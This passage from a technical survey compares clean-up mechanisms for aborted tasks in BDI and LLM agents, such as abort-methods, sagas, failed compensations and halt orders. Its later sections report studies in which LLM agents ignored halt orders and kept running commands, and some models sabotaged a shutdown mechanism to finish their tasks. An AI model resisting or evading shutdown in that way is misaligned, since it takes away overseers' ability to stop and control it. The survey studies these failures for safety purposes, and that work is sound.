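       !writing );
     FAb(!submit, !revoke, !revoke),
     !cancel_number, !cancel_number )
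```

After the approval, the clearance branch stays open and waits for Alice to finish writing. If she cancels before then, the agent revokes the clearance and then cancels the number. This works with constructs the 2007 design already has, but the programmer has to write the revocation in two places and add a branch that only waits. It would be simpler for the agent to store a compensation each time a step finishes, as the StAC language does.

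Clean-up goals work at a higher level than clean-up actions, so they do not depend on which plan the agent used. However, they can lead the agent to undo things it did not do. If a change of company policy has given Alice clearance automatically, an agent with the clean-up goal "no clearance for this paper is in force" would try to remove a clearance it had never requested. If clean-up were attached to actions, the agent would have nothing to reverse. The designer can avoid the problem by limiting the goal to clearances that the agent obtained, according to its log.

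### Reasons to leave finished work alone

Some results are still useful after the task that produced them is aborted. Alice may want her abstract for another conference, and the company may let the paper keep its number. The clearance is less likely to carry over, because the request to her manager includes the details of the conference. A saga that undoes every completed step would cancel the number too, unless someone had marked it to be kept.

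Undoing a finished step can also do harm. Suppose the medical agent's treatment is part of a longer job that ends by booking a follow-up appointment. The patient responds well to the medicine, but the booking fails. Under the rules of Gomes and Alferes, the medicine is an external action with a repair, so the agent gives the patient the countermeasure before it tries the job again, perhaps with the other medicine. The countermeasure suits a bad reaction and is wrong once the treatment has worked, but the pairing of medicine and countermeasure doesn't include that condition.

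Cancelling can cost money as well. WSO2 notes that cancelling a flight usually incurs a fee and that an agent should take large fees into account when it plans, though WSO2's own system does not. Cancelling can also take people's time, as in the production processes that Lessner describes.

These costs also matter when an agent decides whether to abort. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent should estimate the cost of aborting a task and be more committed to tasks with higher abort costs. The estimate depends on which finished sub-tasks the abort would undo. If the agent counts only the methods of active plans, aborting the submission takes two messages while the manager is deciding and one after she has approved it. The agent would then become less committed to the submission once the manager approved it.

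Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, an agent with plan methods leaves the effects of finished steps in place after an abort, while a saga removes them. Neither default suits every effect. Undoing is safer for a hotel booking, which costs money for as long as it stands, but if somebody may reuse a document, it is safer to keep it and tell its owner. An agent could follow this distinction only if the programmer labelled each effect, which neither design requires.

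### Whether methods on actions cost too much

Thangarajah and colleagues cited overhead as a drawback of attaching methods to actions but did not measure it. Their translation allows a rough estimate. Each $\mathrm{FAb}$ adds about five steps to the program inside it: creating an identifier, recording the task as active, starting a goal, deleting the record and ending the goal. The clearance plan has three steps, so one $\mathrm{FAb}$ around the whole plan adds about five steps, while one around each step adds about fifteen.

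The claim is therefore right about their own mechanism, but a method on every action is not the only alternative. Of the three steps, only sending the request has an effect that the agent might need to undo. A saga or the list in Restate's example needs just one entry for each such action, and adding it should take very little time compared with sending a message and waiting for an answer. The 2015 translation already puts a check before every ordinary step, so a little extra work at each step is evidently acceptable there.

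*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* has the closest measurements, but it compares logging with recovery by an LLM, not with methods attached to plans. According to the conference abstract, logging had an advantage of 10 times or more on complex problems, though another version of the abstract gives a lower figure. The results suggest that logging each action adds acceptable overhead when every step already involves a model call. They can't show how much it would slow down a BDI interpreter, which takes many fast internal steps.

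Memory probably matters less than the 2007 objection implies, as long as the agent deletes its records when the whole job ends. Alice's submission would need two or three entries. A log that also supports repairs to goals completed long ago has to keep its entries longer, so storage could become a problem.

The programmer's effort may matter more than running time. The 2015 example has two abort-methods, one for the submission plan and one for the plan that asks the manager. Attaching clean-up to actions instead would take three compensations, for allocating the number, sending the request and registering the form, plus a fourth if the agent could withdraw a submitted paper. Abort-methods on plans need less code in this small library. But if ten plans sent the same kind of request, one compensation could replace ten abort-methods.

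### A benchmark for half-finished tasks

One way to compare the approaches is to abort the same task at every point it can reach and check what remains. Alice's submission has eight such points, not counting small internal steps. At the first, the agent has done nothing, and at the second, it has a number and Alice is writing the abstract. After that, the clearance is unrequested, pending or granted, and in each case she is either still writing or has finished, which gives $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$.

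The following results come from working through the specifications by hand, assuming every abort arrives between steps. The right outcome is to remove the number and any request or clearance.

| Clean-up | Right outcome | Needless cancellation | Something left behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the task | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Abort-methods as given in the 2015 article | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Log, with the goal "no request is pending" | 6 | 0 | 2 |
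| Log or saga, with clean-up that also covers a granted clearance | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Abort-methods would also get all eight right if the programmer added tests for the number and the request and had the submission plan revoke a granted clearance. The example therefore shows what happens when the programmer leaves the tests out, as Harland and colleagues did in their own illustration, not that plan methods are unable to handle finished steps. Every interruption in the Orpheus runs comes just after the agent has sent the request, one of the positions where the methods work without the tests. None of the runs covers a granted clearance or a missing number.

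Eight positions in one invented task are not enough evidence to choose between the approaches. A useful benchmark would need plan libraries of different sizes, including some where several plans share the same actions, and it would interrupt tasks both during and between actions. It would count the effects left behind and the needless or harmful clean-up actions, and record the fees and time spent on clean-up. Several programmers would need to write the clean-up for each approach, so that the benchmark could also measure how long this took and how often they forgot a case.

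Nobody seems to have published such a test for BDI agents. Mohammadi and colleagues came close with Atomix, counting how many tasks an LLM agent finished with nothing left over. But they injected faults into tool calls instead of having a person cancel a task that was going well, and they did not include methods attached to plans. A benchmark would also need people to decide beforehand which results the agent should keep. Otherwise, a saga that cancelled everything would get a perfect score even if it threw away a paper number that Alice wanted for the next conference.

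## When the clean-up fails or is itself interrupted

The comparison of Alice's eight stopping points assumes that every cancellation works. But withdrawing a clearance request is an action like any other. The manager's office can reject the withdrawal, the mail server can lose it, and more urgent work can interrupt it.

### The assumption that clean-up always works

In 2007, Thangarajah and colleagues assumed that abort-methods always finish, never fail, and are never aborted themselves. Harland and colleagues extended these assumptions to suspend- and resume-methods and ruled out suspending any of them. This prevents an endless cascade. If cancelling the request could fail, it would need its own clean-up, which could also fail and need another.

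The assumption applies to the method as a whole, so individual steps inside it may still fail. The clearance plan's abort-method fails only when the agent has no plans left for cancelling the request.

Both papers call the assumption pragmatic and acknowledge that real methods can fail. When one does, an agent with no better mechanism stops executing it "with no further deliberation". If a resume-method can't get back the resources its plan needs, the agent drops the goal by default. Harland and colleagues prefer a resume-method that has the agent abort the goal instead, presumably because an abort would at least run the clean-up. The 2007 paper left weaker assumptions to future work, and the later article kept the original one.

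### A rejected cancellation

Suppose Alice can't travel, so the agent aborts the submission, but the office rejects the cancellation because someone there has already opened the request. The paper number still has to be cancelled. Stopping the failed clean-up method doesn't settle whether the submission plan should now run its own clean-up method.

The 2007 translation does settle this, because it joins the abort-method $P_A$ and the failure-method $P_F$ as $(?\mathit{sa}(w);\ P_A)\triangleright P_F$, so the agent also runs $P_F$ when $P_A$ fails. The clearance plan's failure-method is empty and succeeds at once. The agent then deletes $a(w)$, and the submission plan cancels the number. If that cancellation fails too, the agent tries it once more, because the submission plan uses the same cancellation as its abort-method and its failure-method. The paper doesn't mention this retry, so it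 is probably unintended.

If $P_A$ and $P_F$ both fail, the agent never deletes $a(w)$, so the task permanently counts as active. This causes a problem if the submission is part of a larger $\mathrm{Goal}$ that the agent is also aborting. The larger goal can end only when nothing beneath it is active, so CAN keeps restarting its program. The agent immediately aborts each new submission plan and runs its abort-method, which sends another cancellation. The assumption was supposed to exclude this kind of endless clean-up.

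In the 2015 translation, the agent removes a plan's active marker only after the plan's abort-method succeeds, so a failed method leaves the marker in place. A parent cleans up only when none of its children has the marker, so the submission plan waits and the number stays live. The clearance goal might restart its plan, since goals in CAN persist. The agent would then abort the plan immediately and retry the cancellation, repeating this until the office accepted it. The printed rules don't settle whether this restart happens.

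Under the 2010 rules that Bordini and Hübner gave for Jason, a failed clean-up plan ends the whole intention. That prevents a cascade, but the submission's clean-up plan never runs. In current versions of Jason it does run, so the agent cancels the number. The clean-up plan in the earlier Jason sketch ends with a deliberate `.fail`, so it fails whether the withdrawal succeeds or is rejected, and the submission's clean-up plan can distinguish the two cases only by inspecting the error label.

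In SPARK, a meta-level procedure could retry the cancellation or send Alice a message. Neither CAN paper gives an example. A meta-level procedure can also fail, and that failure would need handling too.

This is what each approach leaves behind after the rejection, if the rejection is final:

| Approach | Clearance request | Paper number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the task | Pending, with no attempt to cancel it | Live |
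| Abort-methods, 2007 translation | Pending | Obsolete |
| Abort-methods, 2015 translation | Pending | Live |
| Jason, 2010 rules, failure inside the clearance clean-up plan | Pending | Live |
| Jason since version 2.5 | Pending | Obsolete |
| SPARK with a meta-level procedure | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure |
| Clean-up goals | Withdrawn if another plan works, otherwise pending | Obsolete if the agent goes on to its other clean-up goals |
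| Saga with no rule for failed compensations | Pending | Live |

The entry for clean-up goals is conditional because, according to Thangarajah and colleagues, Unruh's group also assumed that clean-up doesn't fail.

Carrying on with the clean-up leaves one thing behind instead of two, so it seems better than stopping unless the office files requests under the paper number. In that case, carrying on may leave the agent unable to withdraw the request later. To choose correctly, the agent would need to know which clean-up steps depend on one another, and none of these designs records that.

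What the agent should do next also depends on why the withdrawal was rejected. If the office refused because the manager had already approved the request, there is nothing left to withdraw, so the agent should ask her to revoke the clearance instead of retrying.

### Retrying, going forward, and asking a person

The saga guarantee holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds. Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged in 1987 that a buggy compensation would leave the system unable to finish the job or undo it. Research on transactions describes three ways to handle this, each of which places requirements on the actions involved.

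The simplest response to a failed clean-up is to retry the compensation until it succeeds. If each attempt fails independently with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $q^n$. For example, if a mail server loses one message in ten, three attempts all fail with probability 1 in 1,000. If the refusal is permanent, $q = 1$ and retrying doesn't help. The compensation must be idempotent, because the agent may retry after missing the confirmation of an attempt that worked. The agent must also keep its list of outstanding compensations somewhere that survives a crash.

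A job can also have a point of no return. Database researchers sort steps into those that the system can compensate, those that are certain to succeed if it retries them, and a pivot, which is neither. A safe job with one pivot has the order

$$c_1,\ \ldots,\ c_k,\ \ p,\ \ r_1,\ \ldots,\ r_m.$$

If a step $c_i$ or the pivot $p$ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Once $p$ has succeeded, the system only goes forward, retrying each $r_i$ until it succeeds. In Alice's case, the pivot could be sending the paper to the conference, followed by filing a copy and telling her co-authors. If she changed her mind during these later steps, the agent would finish them and then treat withdrawing the paper as a new task.

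The CAN assumption in effect makes the start of every abort-method a point of no return. That is reasonable if each step in the method is certain to succeed eventually, but the language doesn't check this condition. A programmer could check by hand, and would find that marking a number as obsolete probably meets it but withdrawing a request from another person doesn't.

The remaining option is to hand the problem to a person. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested that a programmer could repair the faulty compensation and let the saga continue. They thought the delay acceptable because a saga holds no locks while it waits. But Alice's submission may still hold one of the department's three conference places, so the delay could keep Bob from getting it. Escalation also works only if the person can find out what the agent did and has the authority to fix it, and if the half-finished state does no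 harm in the meantime. Escalation therefore suits a pending clearance request, which can wait until Monday, but not a moving robot.

### Actions that take time

Harland and colleagues assume that actions are atomic. This works for sending an email, but if the action is driving a robot across a building, the robot could keep going for several minutes after the agent has decided to stop.

Dennis and Fisher drop the assumption in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, a 2014 University of Liverpool report. In one of their examples, a simulated spacecraft flew to an asteroid. The agent started the manoeuvre with a single action and then waited until the craft was in position. If a thruster failed beyond repair, separate plans with no link to that action had to detect the failure, drop the goal and send abort messages to the control system.

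Their remedy is to describe each action $C$ by six parts:

$$\langle C,\ \mathit{Pre},\ \mathit{Post},\ \varphi_s,\ \varphi_f,\ \varphi_a\rangle.$$

$\mathit{Pre}$ must hold before the action starts, and the agent adds $\mathit{Post}$ to its beliefs if the action succeeds. The condition $\varphi_s$ means that the action has ended and succeeded, $\varphi_f$ that it has ended and failed, and $\varphi_a$ that it is still running and needs an abort. Both $\varphi_f$ and $\varphi_a$ count as failure. Every action that may need an abort has a corresponding action, $\mathrm{abort}(C)$, which stops it.

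When the agent reaches $C$ in a plan $C;P$, it starts the action and suspends the goal. What happens next depends on which condition becomes true:

| Condition | State of the goal | What replaces $C;P$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\varphi_s$ | Active | $P$, the rest of the plan |
| $\varphi_f$ | Pending, so the agent can drop it or plan again | Nothing |
| $\varphi_a$ | Active | $\mathrm{abort}(C);\ \mathit{fail}$ |

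In the last case, the plan fails after the action has stopped, and the agent looks for another way to achieve the goal. The rule stops only the current action, so if earlier steps of the plan need clean-up, the agent still needs something like an abort-method.

Dennis and Fisher illustrate the rules with a wheeled robot that moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$. If the motors are off, the move has succeeded if the robot is at $(0,2)$ and failed if it is anywhere else, such as $(0.25, 0.3)$. The move needs an abort if the motors are on and the robot is getting further from its target. This happens when damaged motors take the robot from $(0.5, 1.5)$ to $(0.6, 1.6)$, which increases its distance from the target from $\sqrt{0.5}$ to $\sqrt{0.52}$. The inequality in the printed condition is the wrong way round, so it would abort a robot that was getting closer, but the intended meaning is clear from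 the text.

The abort is also an action with duration, and it can fail. In one version of the example, the agent orders the motors to stop at about 5.6 seconds, and the stop counts as failed if they are still running half a second later. They are still running at 6.2 seconds, so the rule for $\varphi_f$ applies. The agent records the failure, clears the plan and returns the goal to the pending state, with the motors still on. No rule makes it try to stop them again. The robot's move action doesn't require the motors to be off, so the agent could choose a new move while the old one was still running.

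Without the time limit, the agent would wait until the motors stopped, possibly forever. Timing out is not a good outcome either, but it at least gives the agent a belief that other plans can react to, for example by cutting the power or calling a person. It would help to distinguish an action that has ended in failure from one that has run out of time, because the second still needs something to stop it. Dennis and Fisher also set the abort condition of the stop command to false, so it is never aborted in turn and the cascade ends there. They had not implemented the rules when they wrote the report.

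Alice's cancellation would fit the same scheme if the office took three days to answer. It would succeed if the office confirmed it, fail if the office refused, and need attention if no answer had come after a week. The agent could do other work while it waited, because Dennis and Fisher's approach suspends only the waiting goal.

### Clean-up and the agent's other work

An agent will usually have other intentions running during a slow clean-up. Harland and colleagues give suspending and aborting precedence over the agent's normal deliberation and action. Taken literally, this would let the clean-up of a minor task delay an urgent one. In their prototype, though, the agent keeps pursuing the writing goal while it cancels the clearance request after Alice's promotion. The precedence therefore seems to apply to the decision to stop and not to every step of the clean-up.

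Clean-up and other work can interfere with each other when they run at the same time. Suppose the agent is cancelling the number just as the plan for Alice's companion paper is about to cite it. Researchers have used the goal-plan tree to detect such conflicts between goals, but an abort-method isn't a step in the plan, so a check of the tree alone would miss the cancellation. The programmer could add the methods to the tree as possible steps, but this would produce many warnings about aborts that never happen.

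Jason does not protect clean-up plans from being dropped. The failed plan stays beneath the clean-up plan in the stack, so the intention still contains the goal. If the funding disappears while the agent is withdrawing the clearance request, calling `.drop_intention(submission(P))` also removes the clean-up plan, perhaps between two of its steps. A programmer could protect the withdrawal by starting it as a separate intention with `!!`, but the agent would then no longer wait for it before cancelling the number.

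Alice may also change her mind during the clean-up. In the 2011 design by Thangarajah and colleagues, a goal in the aborting state accepts no other commands, so the agent would finish cancelling and then start a new submission. For Alice, this means only a new number and a new request, but a robot halfway through returning its equipment to the store could waste an hour. Letting the agent abandon the clean-up would save that hour, but the agent would need to know which parts of the original task were still in place.

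### Testing the rules

None of the five interrupted cases in Orpheus includes a clean-up that fails, so there is no evidence yet about which rule works best. A simple calculation shows that the choice can matter. Suppose an aborted task needs $m$ independent clean-up actions, each of which fails with probability $q$. If the agent carries on after a failure, it leaves $mq$ effects behind on average. If it stops at the first failure, it leaves

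$$m - \sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-q)^i.$$

If each clean-up action has a one in ten chance of failing, an agent with two actions leaves an average of 0.2 undone if it carries on after a failure, and 0.29 if it stops at the first one. With ten actions, the averages are 1 and about 4.1. If every failure is temporary, allowing three attempts at each action and then carrying on reduces the average for ten actions to 0.01. These figures assume that no clean-up action depends on another, which is false for a request filed under a paper number.

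An experiment could start from the eight stopping points and make the clean-up go wrong. Some cancellations would fail once and then work, some would never work, and others would work but their confirmation would be lost. The agent would sometimes crash between two cancellations, and other intentions would compete for its time. The rules to compare are stopping, carrying on, retrying a fixed number of times, waiting until the cancellation succeeds, and asking a person.

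Besides counting leftover effects, the experiment should record repeated cancellations, delays to other tasks, interruptions to people, and whether the agent's beliefs about what is left over are correct. Accuracy matters because an agent that knows a request is still pending can tell Alice, while one that wrongly believes it has withdrawn the request gives her no reason to check.

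## Stopping at once or cleaning up first when someone orders a halt

When Alice tells her agent to abort the submission, the agent still sends two messages, one to her manager and one to the registry. She wants it to send them if she is calling off a conference trip, but she wants it to send nothing if she has just noticed that it is emailing the wrong people. She might use the same word in both cases, and the agent may not know her reason.

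### Arguments on each side

The main argument for stopping at once is that clean-up relies on the same beliefs, plans and permissions as the work before it. An agent that has confused Alice's paper with Bob's will withdraw Bob's clearance request. The person who orders a halt may have noticed a fault that the agent can't see. An instant halt is also easy to check, because any later message from the agent is a sign that something is wrong. If the agent may clean up, somebody has to read its messages to find out whether it is cleaning up or continuing the work.

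Harland and colleagues generally prefer aborting a task to dropping it, but they accept dropping it when an emergency needs an urgent response. They give no example, and "emergency" could cover two different situations. The emergency may be somewhere else, as when a rescue robot leaves its search to carry a survivor. The robot is short of time but could clean up later. Or the task itself may be causing the harm, as when a robot is pushing against a person. Dropping the task may not be enough then, because the motors keep running until the agent or somebody else switches them off.

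The argument for cleaning up first is that what the agent has started still affects other people after it stops. Alice's manager keeps reviewing the request, and the paper number holds a conference place that Bob could use. Dropping the task deletes the agent's running plans, which show whom it has contacted, so whoever cleans up later has to work from a log, if there is one. People may also hesitate to halt an agent if they expect to spend the afternoon cleaning up after it.

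A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the person ordered the halt because the agent was faulty. Let $c$ be the cost of the leftovers that a working agent would have removed, and $h$ the extra harm that a faulty agent would do by cleaning up. Cleaning up is better on average if

$$(1-p)\,c > p\,h.$$

If one halt in twenty is due to a fault, stopping at once is better than cleaning up first only if a faulty clean-up would do more than 19 times as much harm as the leftovers. That is unlikely if the agent can only withdraw requests, but quite possible if it can delete the company's files.

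The agent could choose better between stopping at once and cleaning up first if it knew why someone had ordered the halt. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard halt message for LLM agents that includes a reason, such as an operator's request, an exceeded budget or a suspected compromise. An agent could clean up after an operator's request but stop at once after a suspected compromise. The proposal doesn't link the reasons to different kinds of clean-up, however.

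### Freezing the task before deciding

The procedure for suspending a task suggests a middle course, because it pauses the whole subtree before the agent decides what to do with each part. Applied to a halt, it would go like this:

1. The agent freezes the task and everything beneath it.
2. It reports what it has left unfinished, such as one pending request and one live paper number.
3. Alice, or a rule she has approved beforehand, decides whether it should clean up.
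4. It cleans up within set limits and reports anything that remains.

The 2015 abort procedure also stops all ordinary steps immediately, but it then runs the abort-methods right away. Freezing first lets Alice prevent them from running. It also leaves the running plans in place, so the agent can still clean up an hour later. However, the request stays pending and the conference place stays taken while she decides.

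The suspend procedure would need some changes before it could serve as a halt. A suspend-method may let a subtask continue, which is useful for a half-filled registration form but violates an order to stop everything. Thangarajah and colleagues (2008) also resume a suspended task by default once its reconsideration condition is true. That default would have to be removed, because a task that a person has halted should restart only with that person's permission.

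The freeze also lets an action in progress run to its end, even if the action is moving a robot. Tasks outside the subtree carry on too, including any that the agent started as separate intentions or delegated to another agent.

### Limits on what the agent may do afterwards

The published abort procedure sets no deadline for clean-up. A programmer could add one with the constructs that CAN already has, by replacing the abort-method $P_A$ with

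$$\mathrm{Goal}(\mathit{clean},\ \mathit{late}\lor\mathit{haltnow},\ P_A)\ \triangleright\ {+\mathit{leftover}}.$$

The agent runs $P_A$ until it believes that everything is clean. If the deadline passes first, $\mathit{late}$ becomes true, the rules for $\mathrm{Goal}$ discard the rest of $P_A$, and the agent records that something is left over. The program ends successfully in both cases, so the parent task can go on to its own clean-up. The program can overrun the deadline by at most the length of one action.

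The cancellations must be idempotent, because a $\mathrm{Goal}$ restarts its program if the program ends too early. The wrapper also works only with the 2015 translation, because under the 2007 translation the agent would abort the new $\mathrm{Goal}$ before its first step.

If each clean-up method has its own deadline, the deadlines add up, because a parent waits for its children. With ten minutes per method and three levels of the tree to clean up, the agent may still be working half an hour after the halt. A single deadline for the whole abort is easier for Alice to understand, but a slow withdrawal could use up the time needed to cancel the paper number. The programmer can prevent this by reserving some time for each level.

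The belief $\mathit{haltnow}$ is for a second order that cuts the clean-up short. In the published designs, nobody can abort an abort-method, so Alice could not stop a misguided clean-up before it finished. Operating systems such as Unix solve this with two signals, one that requests that a program end and lets it tidy up, and another that ends it without letting it tidy up. In Jason, `.drop_intention` could serve as the second order, but it leaves no record of the clean-up steps that remained.

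Limiting which actions the agent takes is harder, because an abort-method can adopt goals, and the agent chooses plans for those goals at run time. So Alice can't tell from the instruction `!cancel` what the agent will do.

A BDI agent's plans come from a stored library, though, so a programmer can work out in advance what the clean-up might do. The programmer lists the steps in the abort-method, adds the steps of every plan that could handle a goal on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The clean-up can include only the actions on the final list. If the list for `!cancel` contains only an email and a phone call, Alice can approve it. If it includes closing the department's account, she can ask for a different method. This doesn't work for an agent that generates new plans as it runs.

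Munirathinam's proposal for LLM agents sets a much looser limit. An agent told to halt should complete only the smallest step that leaves a safe state, then report what it has done. The rules also forbid any further commands or tool calls, and the paper doesn't define a safe state. A designer would have to decide whether withdrawing a clearance request is allowed.

### Promises to other agents

Some of what an agent leaves behind consists of promises. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, give rules for what happens to an agent's promises when its goals change, and the other way round. They write a commitment as $C(x, y, s, u)$, which means that agent $x$ promises agent $y$ to bring about $u$ if $s$ comes true. If Alice's agent has hired a copy editor, for example, it has the commitment

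$$C(\mathit{agent},\ \mathit{editor},\ \mathit{edited},\ \mathit{paid}).$$

The commitment is conditional until the editor has edited the paper. After that it is detached, so the agent owes the payment. Cancelling a commitment violates it once it is detached, but not while it is conditional.

For a halted submission, the rules work out as follows:

| The promise when Alice orders the halt | What the agent may do under the rules |
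| --- | --- |
| The editor has not finished editing | Cancel the offer, without a violation |
| The agent had suspended the offer while the paper was on hold | Reactivate the offer, then cancel it |
| The editor has finished | Adopt the goal of paying her |
| The agent promised a co-author that it would submit the paper, and she has done her share | Start an identical submission goal, or cancel the promise and violate it |

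The last row shows a risk for any halt. Telang and colleagues include a rule called "persist", under which an agent whose goal has failed or ended takes up an identical goal if it still owes someone the result. The rule applies whether the goal ended by accident or because a person ordered the agent to abandon it. An agent that followed it could therefore start submitting the paper again as soon as it finished aborting the submission. To prevent this, a halt has to disable the rule for that goal or settle the commitment.

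The least damaging way to settle the commitment is for the co-author to release the agent from it, which avoids a violation. The agent has to ask her and wait for an answer, which it can't do after an instant halt. Someone else could also take over the promise; for instance, Alice might submit the paper herself. Telang and colleagues leave this kind of delegation out of their rules.

The rule for withdrawing an offer also needs a small correction. It applies to every active commitment, including detached ones, so the agent can cancel a payment it owes if the editor finishes after the agent drops the goal but before it withdraws the offer. Restricting the rule to conditional commitments would prevent this.

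Telang and colleagues state that their rules can always bring an agent's goals and commitments into a coherent state, but leave the proofs to later work. Even if this is proved, the agent could still break its promises, because their definition counts an abandoned goal together with a violated commitment as coherent. In that case, the agent is no longer pursuing anything it has given up.

Rustogi and colleagues limit cancellation with metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. A company could use one to require an agent to notify everyone affected before cancelling a promise. This works only if the agent outlasts its tasks, as their approach requires. If Alice halts the submission, the agent can still write to the editor, but if she shuts down the whole agent, it can't notify anybody. The report it gives when it freezes should therefore list its outstanding promises as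 well as its unfinished actions.

### Whether language-model agents stop

BDI semantics assumes that the agent obeys the stop signal. In an LLM agent, the model usually chooses each next action, so whether it stops has to be tested experimentally.

Munirathinam gave LLM agents a routine check of a server's disk space, memory, load and running processes. After the agent's first or second command, the test system told it to halt, either at the end of the command's output or in a separate conversation message, with half of the trials using each method. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, stopped in none of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned a halt in the command output but always mentioned one in the conversation, though usually only after they had finished the job.

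The result depends on the model. In the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the halt appeared in the command output. Munirathinam also cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, up to 97 per cent of the time for one model, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

To make stopping more reliable, Munirathinam moved the decision out of the model and into a program that scanned every tool result for the halt message and ended the agent's loop when it found one. In a separate test on a simulated task, six models with this program stopped in all 120 trials. Without it, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials on the same task and took 195 further actions in total. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design, since a model can't continue once its loop has ended.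 In BDI terms, ending the loop drops the intention, and it also prevents the model from taking the small safe step that the halt message allows. The trials didn't measure the consequences of losing that step.

### Actions that continue after the stop

Ending the model's loop doesn't necessarily end the tools it has started. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six frameworks for building LLM agents, using small scripted programs with no model. Once the caller knows a run has been stopped, the run should have no further effects.

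In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the caller had seen the cancellation. When Khan wrote the tool as code that Python can interrupt, the three frameworks tested this way stopped cleanly. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, failed even with interruptible code. A user who presses "cancel" can't see which kind of tool is running.

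*Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which a tool wrote one record in each of twelve stages, and the system requested cancellation after the third. The tool could stop early if it checked for cancellation before each record. Without those checks, it wrote all twelve records, yet the system still listed the task as cancelled. A BDI interpreter avoids much of this problem by returning to its main loop after each action, although an action that takes a long time still causes it.

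Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks that every action has to pass through, and it blocked all the violations among actions that did. The gate refuses actions from cancelled runs, which amounts to an instant halt. An abort-method belongs to the run that it cleans up after, so the gate would refuse its actions too. A designer who wanted clean-up would have to let it finish before reporting the run as cancelled, or start it as a separate run with its own approval. Khan leaves rollback and compensation outside the scope of the gate.

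### Pausing, resuming and changing the task

Several frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action, which resembles the freeze in the suspend procedure. Khan found that in all five frameworks with such a pause, an action in a parallel branch could go ahead while the agent was waiting, so a rejection could come too late to prevent that action.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows to find out which actions still run after a pause. All 577 actions in the same execution step as the pause ran. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. LangGraph therefore holds back work it has not yet scheduled. BDI agents also let running actions finish, but a LangGraph step can contain several actions, so more of them can run despite a pause.

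When live models controlled the frameworks, actions escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks designed to provoke the problem. On τ-bench customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem arose only when an attack induced it.

Resuming can also go wrong. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from its beginning and repeats any action the step took before asking for approval. If the step had already given Alice a paper number, she would get a second one. LlamaIndex Workflows, the Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this by keeping the finished work.

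Users also redirect agents without stopping them. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) adapted 165 web tasks so that the user's first request was incomplete, wrong or too detailed. The user then sent a correction 60 per cent of the way through the run. Six models continued from that point, and the researchers checked whether each model achieved the corrected goal.

When the correction added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded most often, in about 55 per cent of tasks, while the weakest model succeeded in fewer than a quarter. Opus took about one action fewer than in the uninterrupted runs, so it was not generally starting over. In one failure, an agent was comparing travel times when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route.

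Success also rose with the number of corrections. For Opus, it rose from 5 per cent with none to 42 per cent with three. Each message contained information that the agent needed for the task, so the rise doesn't show that interruptions help. The benchmark also doesn't test abandonment, because its "retractions" remove a detail from the request and the user still wants the rest done.

### Whether they tidy up

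The controls for stopping LLM agents mostly work like dropping an intention. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several systems. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another, lets a user cancel one task at a time but doesn't guarantee that cancellation will work. AutoGen, Microsoft's older agent framework, can cancel interruptible tools but lets other tools and the current message finish. CrewAI can limit time and the number of steps but has no stop command.

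*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that can cancel a subtask that has gone to the wrong website or is repeating an error. The system kills the subtask's process, marks the subtask as cancelled and lets dependent tasks continue. The instructions for cancelling cover the process and the task list but not any form the subtask had submitted, so Alice's manager would still have the request.

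*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding agent that must delete its own temporary files, leave other people's files alone, and check the folder before it can report success. Limiting clean-up to the agent's own files also makes sense after a halt. But the agent applies these rules when it finishes a task, so a user who cancels a run halfway may find the temporary files still there.

In BDI terms, these systems compare as follows:

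| BDI mechanism | Nearest equivalent in these LLM systems |
| --- | --- |
| An abort signal that reaches every active subtask | Cancellation of a run or a single task, which some running tools outlast |
| A freeze of the whole subtree | A pause for approval that doesn't hold back actions in the same step |
| Abort-methods, run from the bottom up | None in these stop controls. The compensation systems RAC and Atomix come closest |
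| Resume-methods and checks on in-conditions | Saved state and replay, which can repeat finished actions |
| A stored plan library, from which a programmer can list possible clean-up actions | Usually none, because the model chooses its actions as it runs |

None of these studies counts what remains from a halted agent's actions before the halt, and no published study seems to. Munirathinam's server check was read-only. The trials on the simulated task counted actions taken after the stop, as did Khan and *Nexus*. Zou and colleagues checked only whether the agent reached the user's final goal.

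Zou and colleagues' web tasks would be a good start for such a test, because the agents make lasting changes to the sites. Researchers could replace each retraction with an order to abandon the task, and compare the site with its state before the run. They would need to test an instant halt, a halt with a fixed time for clean-up, and a freeze followed by a person's decision. For each, they would count the changes still in place and the changes the agent made after the order, and measure how long it took to stop.
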